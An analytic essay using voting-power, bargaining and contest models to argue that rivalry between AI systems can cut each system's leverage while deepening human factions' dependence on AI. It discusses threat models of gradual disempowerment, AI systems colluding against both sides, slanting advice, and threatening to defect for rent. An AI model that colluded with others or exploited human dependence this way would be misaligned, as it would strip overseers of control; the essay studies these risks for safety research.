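# How rivalry between AI systems can lower each system's leverage and raise AI power overall

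## The argument and its terms

Rivalry between AI systems can limit what any one of them obtains from people while increasing the power of AI systems as a whole. The argument starts with a contest between two factions, meaning human sides such as states, parties, armies or firms. Suppose the factions are evenly matched, and one AI system is so good at planning, persuading or fighting that whichever faction has its help will win. That system is a kingmaker, a third party too weak to win alone whose support decides which of two rivals wins. It can demand a lot in return for its help, because each faction knows that the other would accept its terms.

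Now add a second AI system, as able as the first, and let it serve the other side. The contest is even again, and neither system can ask as much as the lone kingmaker could. But both factions now use AI where only one did before, and neither can safely stop, since a faction that gave up AI would face an AI-assisted rival without any. Each also has a reason to hand AI more of its work than the rival does. The argument makes three claims, and any of them could fail on its own:

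1. Rivalry between AI systems reduces what each of them can demand.
2. Rivalry between factions makes both factions rely on AI more heavily.
3. The power that all AI systems hold together, their collective share, therefore rises, although the systems never coordinated.

The argument has no single founding text, but three published works are closest to it. Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) argues that competition pushes firms and armies to cede power to AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, is about institutions that stop needing people. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a scenario with several nearly equal AI companies.

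Hendrycks illustrates the pressure on rival factions with a hypothetical war. Commanders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of their AI systems if they give them more autonomy, and a 100 percent chance of losing the war if they don't and the enemy does. They may well accept the 10 percent risk. If the enemy's commanders face the same odds, both sides hand over authority that neither would have given up in peacetime, and Hendrycks concludes that the AIs themselves would win such a race. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse warn in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that competition may also encourage people to hand society's functions to AI gradually and voluntarily.

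Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, doubts that the incentives point this way. Grace's *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) pictures rival cities, each rushing to haul a wooden horse through its own gates before its enemies do the same, without knowing whether the horse holds treasure or enemy agents. People can act as if they were in a race even when hurrying does not serve them. This undercuts the advice to rely on AI more, but not the prediction that factions will. Military budgets do not yet look like an arms race. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the military analyst Paul Scharre notes that AI takes up roughly 1 percent of the US Department of Defense's budget, and he calls the US-China rivalry an "adoption competition". Adoption matters more to the argument than spending, because an army can come to need a system that costs it very little.

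When two AI systems work against each other, their effects on the contest cancel out, but a faction can still lose control of its affairs without its rival gaining any. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that several parties can lose control at the same time. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws a comparison with chimpanzees, which are disempowered even though no single human or human institution rules the world.

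### Leverage, rent, dependence and fallback

Suppose two factions are competing for something worth 100 to each. Without AI, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 50. Only one AI system is available, and the faction that gets its help is certain to win. The help is therefore worth up to 100 to each faction, since the alternative is certain defeat, and competition between them will push their offers close to that. If the system could only stay out of the contest, a faction it refused would still have its even chance and would lose only 50, so being able to join the other side doubles what the system can ask.

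Next, suppose each faction has its own system. A faction whose system withdraws goes from an even chance of winning to none, a loss of 50, so neither system can charge more than that. If an equally good third system is for sale, the faction can replace the one that withdrew, and the price drops to about what the help costs to supply. Yet each faction would still lose 50 by giving up AI altogether while its rival kept it.

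Leverage is what one AI system can obtain by threatening to withhold its help or give it to the other side. In the example, leverage falls from 100 to 50, and then to almost nothing once a substitute exists. Rent is what an AI system receives, in money, resources or authority, beyond what its help costs to supply. Leverage limits how much rent a system can collect, and a system that never uses its leverage collects less than that limit or nothing.

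A faction's dependence on AI is what it would lose by giving up AI while its rival kept it. A faction can depend on AI in general without depending on any one system. For example, a firm that can switch AI suppliers in an afternoon does not depend on any one of them, but it may be unable to operate for a week without AI.

A faction's fallback is the people, skills and equipment with which it could carry on without AI. Bargaining theorists have a related idea, the disagreement point, which is each party's situation if they fail to agree. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models humans and AI as two parties and stresses that bargaining guarantees each party only its disagreement point, not the position it held before the other party appeared. By the same reasoning, a faction that has let its fallback weaken can accept a peaceful and efficient bargain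 with an AI system and still end up worse off than it was before AI.

Mohseni identifies the preferences of AI systems by what they reliably do. For example, a system "demands" authority in return for its help if it reliably gives more help to those who grant it authority. The argument depends only on this behavior and makes no claim about the system's inner life.

Coordination means AI systems acting on a shared plan or agreement, openly or in secret. Similar behavior is not enough, since two systems may each advise their own side to automate faster simply because it would help that side win. The harder cases are copies of one model, or systems run by one developer, which Mohseni notes may bargain as a single party. Two factions that license the same model would then face a single counterpart, without the rivalry that was supposed to limit its leverage.

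### Three measures of collective share

The collective share is the power that all AI systems hold together. There are at least three ways to measure it: the total rent AI systems collect, the share of work and decisions that AI carries out, and the factions' dependence on AI. These measures can move in opposite directions, as they do in the example above.

| | One AI system for sale | Several interchangeable systems |
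|---|---|---|
| Total rent | close to 100 | close to 0 |
| Factions using AI | one | both |
| Loss from giving up AI while the rival has it | 100, for one faction | 50, for each of two factions |

Rent collapses and the use of AI doubles, but total dependence stays the same. The "therefore" in the third claim leaves out a step, because more rivals at the same stakes do not by themselves make the factions more dependent in total. Dependence grows if the factions also abandon their fallback. Once a faction has dismissed the staff who used to do the work, giving up AI means losing that work as well as the contest.

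The share of work that AI does can also differ from the degree of dependence on it. An army might use AI for nearly all of its paperwork but keep enough clerks to do it by hand, so it could give up the AI without much difficulty. Or it might use AI for one narrow task, such as picking incoming missiles out of radar data, and be defenseless without it.

Dependence may not amount to power. People depend on electricity, but they buy it at a price not far above cost and do not think of generators as rulers. The difference, if there is one, is that a generator has no aims. AI systems can use the factions' dependence on them only if they act on goals of their own and the factions cannot switch to another supplier. Factions can switch when there are many rival systems, but not if all but one drop out or if the systems coordinate. High dependence with low rent is in that sense unused power, and how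 worrying it is depends on how likely those changes are.

### Playing AI systems against one another

The argument bears on a proposed safeguard against misaligned AI, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers and users did not intend. Since no one can yet rule out misalignment, some writers propose having AI systems check one another. In *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the novelist David Brin takes markets, courts and science as his model and hopes for AIs diverse enough to hold each other accountable and prevent any one from becoming a monolith. The AI researcher Beren Millidge, in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), adds that if the first powerful system turns out badly, a world of many AIs allows later and better ones to supersede it. Millidge also argues that where attack is no easier than defense, the well-behaved majority can contain a rogue, much as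 societies contain criminals, but warns that AIs that devote part of their effort to people may lose ground to AIs that devote none.

Eric Drexler makes the most detailed case in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. Drexler would divide any large task so that some AI systems compete to draft plans, others look for faults in them, humans choose among the plans, specialized agents carry them out in steps, and further systems watch and report. Drexler argues that these systems could collude more easily if they were few, had similar histories and objectives, communicated freely, dealt with each other repeatedly, and could carry out a plot even if a few defected. A designer can reverse each of these conditions by using many systems with different training and opposed objectives, limiting the channels between them, asking one-off questions, and including critics, any one of which could expose the rest.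 Drexler adds that these arrangements are good engineering, so developers would have reasons besides safety to adopt them.

Critics usually reply that sufficiently capable systems would collude anyway. In the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* compares the plan to a city of feuding sociopaths nominally ruled by a few children, who stay in charge only until the sociopaths can take the treasure for themselves. A 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, describes a tribe that tries to decide which of two colonizing nations wins. The nations hate each other far more than they dislike the tribe. But they talk constantly with each other and rarely with the tribe, so each learns what the tribe has offered the other, and they end up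 dividing the spoils at its expense. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, had already raised both possibilities, that powerful systems might keep one another in check and that humanity could lose its power to an unexpected coalition of them.

The argument from rivalry accepts Drexler's point about collusion but raises a different problem. Suppose the systems never conspire, and each faction can punish or replace any system that asks too much. The strategy has then succeeded against each AI system individually, but it has still failed overall if the factions have given up their fallback to keep pace with each other.

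Whether this argument applies to Drexler's proposal depends on who employs the systems. Within one organization, people can set AI systems against each other and still decide how much work to give them. Hostile factions have much less freedom to decide this, because each must respond to what the other does. The harm comes from the rivalry between humans, so a single government using rival AI auditors need not suffer from it unless the government itself has a rival.

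Mohseni finds that even without hostile factions, people can gain only a limited amount when AI systems compete for human partners. Bidding between systems raises the human share of resources, but no further than the value that human cooperation adds. If an AI could produce 90 percent as much without people, bidding can bring people at most 10 percent of the resources, however many systems take part. As AI depends less on people, that maximum falls toward zero.

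### AI systems and the companies that sell them

Most current evidence concerns companies. When a government pays for an AI model, the money goes to the developer, and when a developer refuses a contract term, its managers make that decision. The company has the leverage and collects the rent. An AI system has power of its own only to the extent that it acts on goals that the people in charge of it did not choose or cannot override, for instance by holding back effort or by steering a decision that someone has left to it. Mohseni observes that as long as AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, the other party to the bargain is whoever controls it.

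In *Could a company overpower nations*, an essay for the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra distinguishes the power of AI systems from the power of the companies that make them. Cotra expects every country's military to eventually depend wholly on AI for protection against other countries' AI-run militaries. If the systems on both sides are severely misaligned, they may cooperate to disempower both governments. If they are perfectly obedient, the danger comes from the companies instead. Cotra describes the leading companies as only months apart and two of their best-known products, ChatGPT and Claude, as fairly interchangeable, so each company has little leverage. But if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could become a very large gap in ability, and the police and the army might then have only one usable supplier. In *Is AI Good for Democracy?*, Bruce Schneier and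 Nathan Sanders also identify companies as the winners.

A developer's revenue is therefore poor evidence about the power of AI systems themselves, since none of it goes to the models. The other two measures are better evidence. An army that can no longer plan without a particular kind of model is at the mercy of the companies that sell it, and of the models themselves if they turn out to be misaligned.

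## Bargaining theory: what a second AI does to the first one's leverage

Game theorists' standard measure of a kingmaker's power is the Shapley-Shubik index, which measures how often a participant's support turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik introduced it in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954), mainly to compare the power of members of legislatures and committees. By this measure, replacing one AI system in an evenly matched contest with two half its size gives each half the original's power, so their combined power is unchanged.

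### Counting pivotal participants

Suppose the participants join a coalition one at a time. The pivotal participant is the one whose votes first give the coalition enough to win, and each order of joining has exactly one. LibreTexts' *Calculating Power* explains that the index is calculated by listing every possible order and marking the pivotal participant in each. A participant's index is the number of orders in which it is pivotal divided by the total number of orders, so the indexes add up to 1.

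Suppose winning takes 51 of 100 votes. Factions F and G have 49 each, and an AI system has 2. No participant can win alone, but any two can win together, so the participant who joins second is always pivotal. Each participant comes second in two of the six possible orders, which gives each an index of 1/3. The AI system therefore has as much power as either faction, although each faction has more than 24 times as many votes.

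Shapley and Shubik remark on this pattern in a footnote about shareholders. When two big holders are equal in size, small holders have more power per share than the big ones. This suggests to them that the situation is highly unstable. The situation here is certainly unstable, because if two votes moved from G to F, F would have a majority by itself and the AI system's index would drop to zero.

Now replace the AI system with two independent ones, A and B, with one vote each. A faction with only one of them has 50 votes, which is not enough. The smallest winning coalitions are the two factions together, or one faction with both AI systems. Four participants can join in 24 orders, and A is pivotal in only four of them:

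- F, B, **A**, G
- B, F, **A**, G
- G, B, **A**, F
- B, G, **A**, F

That gives A an index of 4/24, or 1/6, and B has the same. The factions share the other 16 orders equally, so each still has 1/3. The AI systems' combined index is still 1/3.

As the AI systems' weights grow, nothing changes while each of them weighs less than each faction, because the same coalitions win. When all four participants weigh the same, it takes three to win, and whoever joins third is pivotal. Each AI system has 1/4 of the power, and the two together have 1/2. When each AI system outweighs each faction, the roles reverse, so the two AI systems can win together and a single one needs both factions. Each AI system has 1/3, each faction has 1/6, and the AI systems' total is 2/3.

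Neither AI system holds more power than the original kingmaker did, yet together they hold twice as much. This looks like a numerical example of the argument's third claim, but the total rose because the AI systems' combined weight increased, not because there were two of them. Repeating the count for a single AI system with the same combined weight shows this.

| Combined weight of AI, compared with both factions together | One AI system | Two equal AI systems |
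|---|---|---|
| Less | 1/3 | 1/6 each, 1/3 in total |
| Equal | 2/3 | 1/4 each, 1/2 in total |
| More | 1 | 1/3 each, 2/3 in total |

Splitting the AI never raises AI's total power in this example, and lowers it once AI weighs as much as the factions. The argument therefore needs a separate reason why rivalry would increase AI's weight. The index can't provide one because it takes the weights as inputs. Any such reason lies in the factions' race against each other, which contest models describe.

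In each of the four orders listed above, A joins a coalition that already includes B. But if the two systems served opposite sides, as the argument assumes, the vote would be tied at 50 to 50 and neither would be pivotal. Even with the larger weights, an AI system can be pivotal only in a coalition that includes the other one, unless the two hostile factions join forces. The two systems might back the same faction for separate reasons, without plotting together. Still, because the index counts coalitions in which the AI systems join each other, it cannot by itself prove that they would gain power without coordination.

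The Shapley-Shubik index can be misread in other ways. The political scientist William Riker, in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* (1964), describes it as a participant's chance of being the last member added to a minimal winning coalition, which is an attractive position but not the same as getting one's way. Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover, in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, reject the common belief that the index's validity depends on the story about random orders. They distinguish a voter's influence over the outcome from the voter's expected share of the prize. The index measures the expected share, so it is closer to rent than to control.

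Participants that are powerless alone may also have power in pairs. Dall'Aglio, Fragnelli and Moretti (2016), in *Orders of Criticality in Voting Games*, study parties that can threaten a majority only by colluding with others. Suppose a faction with 49 votes governs with the support of three AI systems with one vote each, against a rival with 48. The coalition has 52 votes and can spare any one system, but not two. Competition has removed each system's leverage, but an agreement between any two would restore it.

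### Selling to rivals who fear each other

Voting weights are a poor guide to what a faction would pay. In *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996) worked out how much a seller can charge when a sale to one buyer harms the others. Their opening example is Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles when the Soviet Union broke up. The United States and Russia had no use for the missiles but feared that they would spread to other countries. Ukraine agreed to give them up. In 1994 it got $350 million in American economic aid, another $350 million for dismantling the weapons and $200 million more from President Clinton, and Russia is thought to have canceled about $900 million of Ukrainian debt. Ukraine received all this without selling the missiles, though it also had other reasons to disarm, since by one estimate a working arsenal would have cost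 it more than $5 billion a year.

In the model, a seller has one indivisible good. Each buyer values the good and suffers some harm if another buyer gets it, and the harm can depend on which buyer that is. A buyer can refuse to deal with the seller but will still be harmed if the good is sold to someone else. The seller therefore threatens each buyer that, if it refuses to take part, the good will go to the rival whose ownership would harm it most. As a result, a buyer who gets the good will pay its own value for it plus the harm it would suffer if that rival got it.

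This rule explains the price in the previous section's example, where two evenly matched factions compete for a prize worth 100. Each will pay up to 50 for the AI system's help and another 50 to keep its rival from getting that help.

The seller can also collect from buyers who get nothing. Jehiel and colleagues show that if a sale would harm the other buyers more than the good is worth to any buyer, the seller earns most by selling to no one and charging all of them for not selling. Suppose using AI in the contest destroys 20 of the prize. Exclusive help would then raise a faction from 50 to 80, a gain of 30, while its rival would still lose 50. The AI system could sell its help for 80, which is the buyer's gain of 30 plus the 50 it would lose if its rival got the help. By staying neutral, it could do no work and collect 50 from each faction, for a total of 100, the largest possible rent.

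Unlike a missile, an AI system can run as many copies of itself as the hardware allows, so a lone system could also serve both sides. In the original example, where nothing is destroyed, each faction would pay up to 50 to avoid being the only one without AI. The system would again collect 100, leaving each faction with none of the 50 it could expect before AI appeared.

These sums are upper limits, and they rest on strong assumptions. They assume that the seller can commit to its threats. A faction that doubts an AI system would really go over to the enemy has less reason to pay. Jehiel and colleagues also assume at first that the seller knows what each buyer wants and fears. When they drop this assumption, the seller extracts less, but the main results survive. In one of their examples with two buyers, each buyer's value for the good, and the harm it would do to the other by getting it,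 can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The seller still collects at least 3/8 from each buyer, even one with no chance of getting the good. It also refuses to sell to anyone who values the good at less than 3/4, compared with 1/2 if there were no harm, because selling less often lets it charge more to buyers who don't get the good.

The factions could agree to refuse the AI system's help. If both refuse, each keeps its 50 and pays nothing. But each would be tempted to break the agreement, because the system would offer its help to a lone buyer for slightly less than the help is worth to that buyer. If the factions can pay each other to keep refusing, they can usually do better than by giving in. However, for any agreement the system foresees, it can design an offer that tempts some members to leave. Hostile factions are poorly placed to keep such an agreement together, because they would have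 to trust each other with payments and promises in the middle of a contest.

### When a second seller helps and when it doesn't

When each faction has its own AI system and no substitute for it, each system can charge up to 50, as the previous section showed, so together they can still charge up to 100. In the voting example, splitting the kingmaker likewise left each part with half the original power and the total unchanged.

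The total falls only when factions can replace a system that leaves. Two systems are enough if both can run copies for anyone who pays, because a faction whose system defects to the enemy can hire the other one the same day. Threatening to defect then gives a system no leverage, and the price drops to about cost.

When a second AI system is willing to sell its help, the first also has little to gain from refusing to sell. A deal with one system to stay out of the contest protects a faction only if its rival can't get the same help elsewhere. Similarly, someone who wants to keep a weapon from spreading has to make a deal with every possible supplier. The United States made a separate deal with China, for example, lifting an embargo on satellite exports in return for a promise not to sell certain missiles to Arab countries.

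In the earlier contest where using AI destroys 20 of the prize, a lone system would stay neutral and take 50 from each faction, leaving them with nothing. With two sellers and a price near zero, each faction will use AI whatever the other does, because using it alone brings 80 instead of 50, and using it against a rival who has it brings 40 instead of 0. Both end up with 40, which is much more than the lone system would leave them but less than the 50 they would have had without AI. Both also now rely on AI systems, which the lone system would have kept out of the contest. In this case, competition between AI systems both lowers their rent and increases their use. But the example depends on the lone system preferring neutrality. If it had sold to both sides, they would have used AI just as much, at a higher price.

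A second seller protects the factions much less if its system is worse. Suppose anyone can hire the weaker system at cost, and a faction with the better system beats a faction with the weaker one with probability *p*. Having the better system is worth 100*p* to a faction, and facing it is worth 100(1 − *p*). The most that a faction will pay for exclusive use is the difference:

price limit = 100(2*p* − 1)

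At *p* = 0.5 the systems are equal and the limit is zero. It rises to 20 when the better system wins 60 percent of the time and to 40 at 70 percent. At 100 percent the limit is back at 100, as if the weaker system did not exist. Half of the payment is for the faction's own improved chances and half is for keeping the system from the rival. Jehiel and colleagues suggest that superstars' pay works in a similar way, since it reflects what an employer would lose if a competitor hired them.

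Switching costs have a similar effect even when the systems are equally good. If retraining, lost data and delay would cost a faction 15, its current system can charge up to 15 above cost before the faction has a reason to leave. This limit rises with the cost of switching until it reaches 50, the loss from having no AI at all. An army that needs six months to change systems also has only one supplier in a three-month war. Counting the AI systems on the market can therefore underestimate the leverage of the one a faction already uses.

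### Rival advisers and a single user

An AI system can profit from its position without asking for payment, by slanting its advice. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest formal case that rivalry protects people from this. The paper, first released in September 2025, shows that a person can sometimes do as well with several misaligned AI advisers as with one perfectly aligned adviser.

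The user, called Alice in the paper, must choose an action without knowing all the facts. The AI systems have information she lacks, and each has preferences about what she does. First, each AI provider fixes a rule for how its system will converse, much as a company fixes a model's weights before releasing it. Alice learns how the systems behave, talks to them and then acts. The theorems concern equilibria, situations in which no provider could do better by changing its own rule while the others keep theirs.

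The crucial condition is that Alice's goals lie close to the "convex hull" of the AI systems' goals, meaning that some weighted average of their goals roughly matches hers, even if no single system's goals come close. Collina and colleagues illustrate this with a doctor whose AI advisers come from drug companies. Suppose that drug X is worth 8 to a patient and drug Y is worth 6. Each company's system values the drugs by their worth to the patient, but adds 3 for its own company's drug and subtracts 3 for the competitor's.

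| | Drug X | Drug Y |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 8 | 6 |
| System made by X's company | 11 | 3 |
| System made by Y's company | 5 | 9 |
| Average of the two systems | 8 | 6 |

The system from Y's company is biased toward having the doctor prescribe the worse drug. But the two systems' biases cancel out, so the average of their goals is exactly the doctor's goal. If both systems favored the same company, no weighted average of their goals could remove the bias.

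To prove this, suppose that in some equilibrium the doctor prescribes Y. Either system could switch to honest advice, and the doctor would then prescribe X. That change is worth 2 to the doctor, so it must also raise the systems' average payoff by 2, which means at least one system gains. Here X's system gains 8 and Y's loses 4. X's system therefore has a reason to switch to honest advice, so the original situation was not an equilibrium.

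Collina and colleagues prove three versions of this result. The simplest assumes that Alice consults all the systems and that an aligned adviser could teach her the best action. If the weighted average misses her goals by at most ε, she loses at most 2ε compared with having that adviser. On a scale from 0 to 1, a mismatch of 0.03 would mean a loss of at most 0.06. In the second version, Alice reports her beliefs honestly and usually picks the action that looks best. She still does nearly as well as possible, provided that her knowledge and the systems' knowledge overlap in a suitable way. In the third, she tests every system and then uses only the best one, as a company might before signing a contract. The 2ε limit then holds without any assumption about who knows what.

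Advisers with opposed biases may still withhold information if they ignore each other. In an example from the paper's appendix, a judge hears a prosecutor and a defense attorney about a defendant who is guilty with probability 2/3. The judge's goals are the sum of theirs. If each lawyer behaves as though the judge heard nobody else, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defense attorney vouches for every innocent client and half of the guilty ones, the largest share for which the judge would still acquit. The judge's average payoff is 5/3, compared with 2 under full information. Competition forces the lawyers to reveal the rest of the truth only when each takes the other into account.

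The experimental support is more modest. Collina and colleagues gave a language model 100 differently worded instructions and asked each version to judge 1,000 moral scenarios. The best weighted combination had about 52 percent less squared error than the best single version, measured against the same model's answers to a baseline instruction. On movie ratings by real people, the reduction was 71 to 75 percent. Simple averaging did poorly, and on the movie ratings it did worse than the best single version. These tests show that suitable weights often exist, and the theorems don't require Alice to know them. Because the tests did not involve competing AI systems, the researchers also simulated small games with up to six advisers. In these games Alice always did at least as well as the theory predicts, and she often gained most when a second adviser was added. According to the conference abstract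 of *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, competition did not always help when the convex-hull condition failed.

The theorems also assume that Alice understands how each system behaves and draws the right conclusions from what it tells her. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) finds that when language models compete for audiences, market pressure can erode their alignment and start a race to the bottom. The two results are compatible because Alice rewards the adviser that actually serves her best, while an audience may reward whichever message appeals to it most. The equilibria also rule out only changes that one provider makes alone, so they don't protect Alice from advisers that agree to mislead her together.

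A more important omission for the argument from rivalry is that the model has only one user, Alice. She can stand for many people only if they all want the same thing. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to users with different goals. If providers can tailor their systems to each user, a similar condition ensures that every user does nearly as well as with an aligned adviser that knows only what all the providers know. If each provider has to offer everyone the same system, the guarantee can fail completely. The paper's counterexample has two users and two providers. Each provider would like to inform one user but cares more about keeping the other uninformed. Anything a provider tells one user also reaches the other, so both providers reveal nothing.

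Even in this larger model, each user's payoff depends only on her own action and the state of the world. The model therefore leaves out cases where good advice to one user hurts another, as it does when the users are generals on opposite sides of a war. Suppose each general has a set of rival AI advisers and competition works perfectly, so both get advice as good as a fully aligned system would give. If the two sets of advisers are equally able, each side has the same 50 percent chance of winning it had before, but a general who stopped listening to the advisers would probably lose.

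## Contest theory: why cheaper AI help can deepen both sides' dependence

How much AI the two generals use, and what it costs them, depends on how hard each side decides to fight, which the bargaining examples left out. Contest models are mathematical models that include this decision. Each side chooses its effort, and its chance of winning depends on its share of the total effort.

### The Tullock contest

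The economist Gordon Tullock studied the standard contest model in 1980. It works like a lottery in which each unit of effort is a ticket. If side 1 puts in effort x₁ and side 2 puts in x₂, side 1 wins with probability x₁/(x₁ + x₂), so a side that puts in three times as much effort as its rival wins with probability 3/4. Effort can mean soldiers, advertisements, hours of legal work or the output of an AI system.

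Suppose the prize is worth V to each side, and a unit of effort costs c₁ for side 1 and c₂ for side 2. Side 1 wants to maximize its expected prize minus its costs:

V·x₁/(x₁ + x₂) − c₁x₁

One more unit of effort raises side 1's chance of winning by about x₂/(x₁ + x₂)². Side 1 therefore keeps adding effort until V·x₂/(x₁ + x₂)² has fallen to c₁. Side 2 does the same until V·x₁/(x₁ + x₂)² has fallen to c₂. Adding these two conditions shows that total effort is V/(c₁ + c₂). Substituting that back gives the equilibrium:

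side 1's effort = V·c₂/(c₁ + c₂)²

side 1's payoff = V·c₂²/(c₁ + c₂)²

*Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden, 2026) derives the equilibrium efforts for any number of contestants. With two contestants, its result reduces to this one.

Both sides spend the same amount, even when effort is much cheaper for one of them. The side with cheaper effort gets more effort for its money. When effort is equally expensive for both, each side spends a quarter of the prize and keeps a quarter, however expensive effort is. If effort becomes half as expensive for both, each side puts in twice as much and still spends the same amount.

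### What one seller and two sellers charge

Suppose two factions compete for a prize worth 100. A unit of human effort costs 5, while a unit of AI effort does the same job and costs only 1 to supply. Without AI, each faction puts in 5 units, spends 25, wins half the time, and nets 25 on average.

Suppose first that a single AI system sells its help to whichever faction bids more, supplying effort at cost and taking a fixed fee. The winning bidder then pays 1 per unit of effort, while the other faction pays 5. The winning bidder puts in 13.9 units, wins the contest five times out of six and gets 69.4 before the fee. The other faction gets 2.8. Each will therefore bid up to the difference, 66.7, which the AI system collects as rent. That leaves the winning bidder with 2.8 as well, so a faction loses nothing by refusing the deal.

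A single system could instead sell to both factions at a price of 4 a unit. Each faction then buys 6.25 units and nets 25. The system earns 3 on each of the 12.5 units, or 37.5 in total. If one faction went back to using people while its rival kept AI, it would pay 5 a unit against its rival's 4 and net 19.8, a loss of 5.2.

If two AI systems compete for the factions' business and push the price down to 1.25, each faction buys 20 units and nets 25. Each system earns 0.25 per unit on 20 units, or 5. A faction that went back to using only people would net 4, a loss of 21, because its rival's effort would cost a quarter as much.

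| | People only | One AI, exclusive sale | One AI, sold to both at 4 | Two rival AIs, price 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total rent | 0 | 66.7 | 37.5 | 10 |
| AI effort | 0 | 13.9 | 12.5 | 40 |
| Human effort | 10 | 2.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Each faction nets | 25 | 2.8 | 25 | 25 |
| A faction's loss from giving up AI alone | none | 0 | 5.2 | 21 |

Competition between the AI systems cuts their total rent by 85 percent compared with an exclusive sale. But AI effort nearly triples, and a faction that could have refused AI without loss would now lose 21 by refusing it. The claim that AI's collective share rises therefore holds for two of its three measures, work and dependence, but not for rent.

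AI's share of all effort rises from 83 percent under an exclusive sale to 100 percent with two sellers. But the share is already 100 percent when one system sells to both factions, so adding a second seller in that case increases only the amount of AI effort. This is because people and AI are perfect substitutes in this example, and the factions stop using people entirely as soon as AI is cheaper.

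The result on dependence holds only when a faction's loss from giving up AI is net of the payments it no longer makes, as in the table. The first section's example used the loss before payment. By that measure, the loss here is 66.7 for one faction under an exclusive sale and 26 for each of two factions when the AI systems compete, so total dependence falls from 66.7 to 52. The help is worth a great deal in both cases. Competition changes who keeps that value, and a faction becomes reluctant to give up AI only once it keeps some of it.

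The two rival AI systems could still take that value if they colluded. By threatening each faction that they would serve only its opponent, they could make each one pay a fixed fee of up to 21 on top of the price. The AI systems' total rent would then rise from 10 to as much as 52, with no change in how much AI the factions used.

Competition matters here only because it lowers the price. For any price *p* between 1 and 5 that both factions pay, the totals are:

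AI effort = 50/*p*

total rent = 50(1 − 1/*p*)

loss from giving up AI alone = 25 − 100(*p*/(5 + *p*))²

The number of sellers does not enter the calculation. If a government forced a lone AI company to charge 1.25, the result would be the same AI effort and dependence as two rivals produce. Left to set its own price, a lone system selling to both sides would charge just under 5, rather than 4, and earn almost 40. The factions would then lose almost nothing by giving it up. The system would earn more from an exclusive sale, and more still if it could make each faction pay out of fear of the other, as in the last section.

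As in the bargaining examples, a second seller lowers the price only if the factions can switch between sellers. Suppose each faction has only one possible supplier, and the suppliers charge by the unit. Each supplier earns most by charging 2 more than the other, so both prices climb to 5, the point at which the factions would go back to using people. Total rent is then 40, the same as a single seller could earn by serving both factions.

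### Is military AI competition an arms race?

When the price falls from 4 to 1.25, the AI systems lose 27.5 in rent and the factions gain nothing. The lost rent covers the cost of supplying 27.5 more units of AI effort, and the two sides' extra effort cancels out. Two parties in arbitration who both hire lawyers can end up in a similar position, as can two navies that build battleships against each other.

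Paul Scharre, cited earlier on the Pentagon's budget, nevertheless argues in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military AI competition is not an arms race. He uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, under which two or more roughly comparable nations raise their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, because of each other and not for domestic reasons. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation. In an arms race it exceeds 10 percent and can reach 20 or 25.

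The United States and China arguably qualify as comparable rivals, but Scharre thinks AI fails the spending test. Bloomberg Government counted $5 billion of AI research and development in the Pentagon's fiscal 2020 budget, about 0.7 percent of the total. Scharre adds that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, rather than a weapon. In a 2025 interview with Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he estimated that the US military was at least five years behind the frontier in adopting AI, so a lead of six to twelve months in the technology itself matters little.

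American budget requests have since grown a great deal. The Pentagon asked for $1.5 trillion for fiscal 2027, 42 percent more than the year before, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). The Defense Autonomous Working Group's budget would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion. The government technology publication MeriTalk lists another category, AI and joint command and control, at $58.5 billion. That is nearly 4 percent of the request, although the category is broader than the one Bloomberg counted for 2020.

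Much of this money may never arrive. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that only $1 billion of the working group's request was in the base budget. The Department of War's *DoW FY2027 Mandatory Funding Overview* lists $102.5 billion for "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy" within a $350 billion package of mandatory funds. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, notes that senior Republicans on the appropriations committees had discouraged hopes of a bill to provide that $350 billion. Lackey's company sells planning software to the military and would gain from more spending on it. However, the Senate's defense bill moves nearly $69 billion of the requested one-time money into regular funding, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*.

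Even if Congress funded everything, American figures alone could not meet Wallace's definition, which requires a rival doing the same thing for the same reason. The largest item in the $350 billion package, at $113 billion, is for the defense industrial base, not AI. Chatham House (2026), a London research institute, finds that investment in AI with both civilian and military uses is accelerating worldwide, and names geopolitical tension as one of several causes. This is suggestive, but it is not evidence that two rivals are driving up each other's budgets.

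The contest model offers a better reply to Scharre, because spending is the wrong thing to measure in this model. Each faction spends 25 whether people do all the work, AI costs 4 or AI costs 1.25. An analyst who looked only at budgets would see no race, even as AI replaced every person in the contest and AI effort then more than tripled. Spending can be a poor guide to real weapons programs too. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) describes a US Army program to buy about 340,000 small drones for $1 billion, or roughly $3,000 each. That is a tiny share of the Pentagon's budget, but it could change how every combat unit fights.

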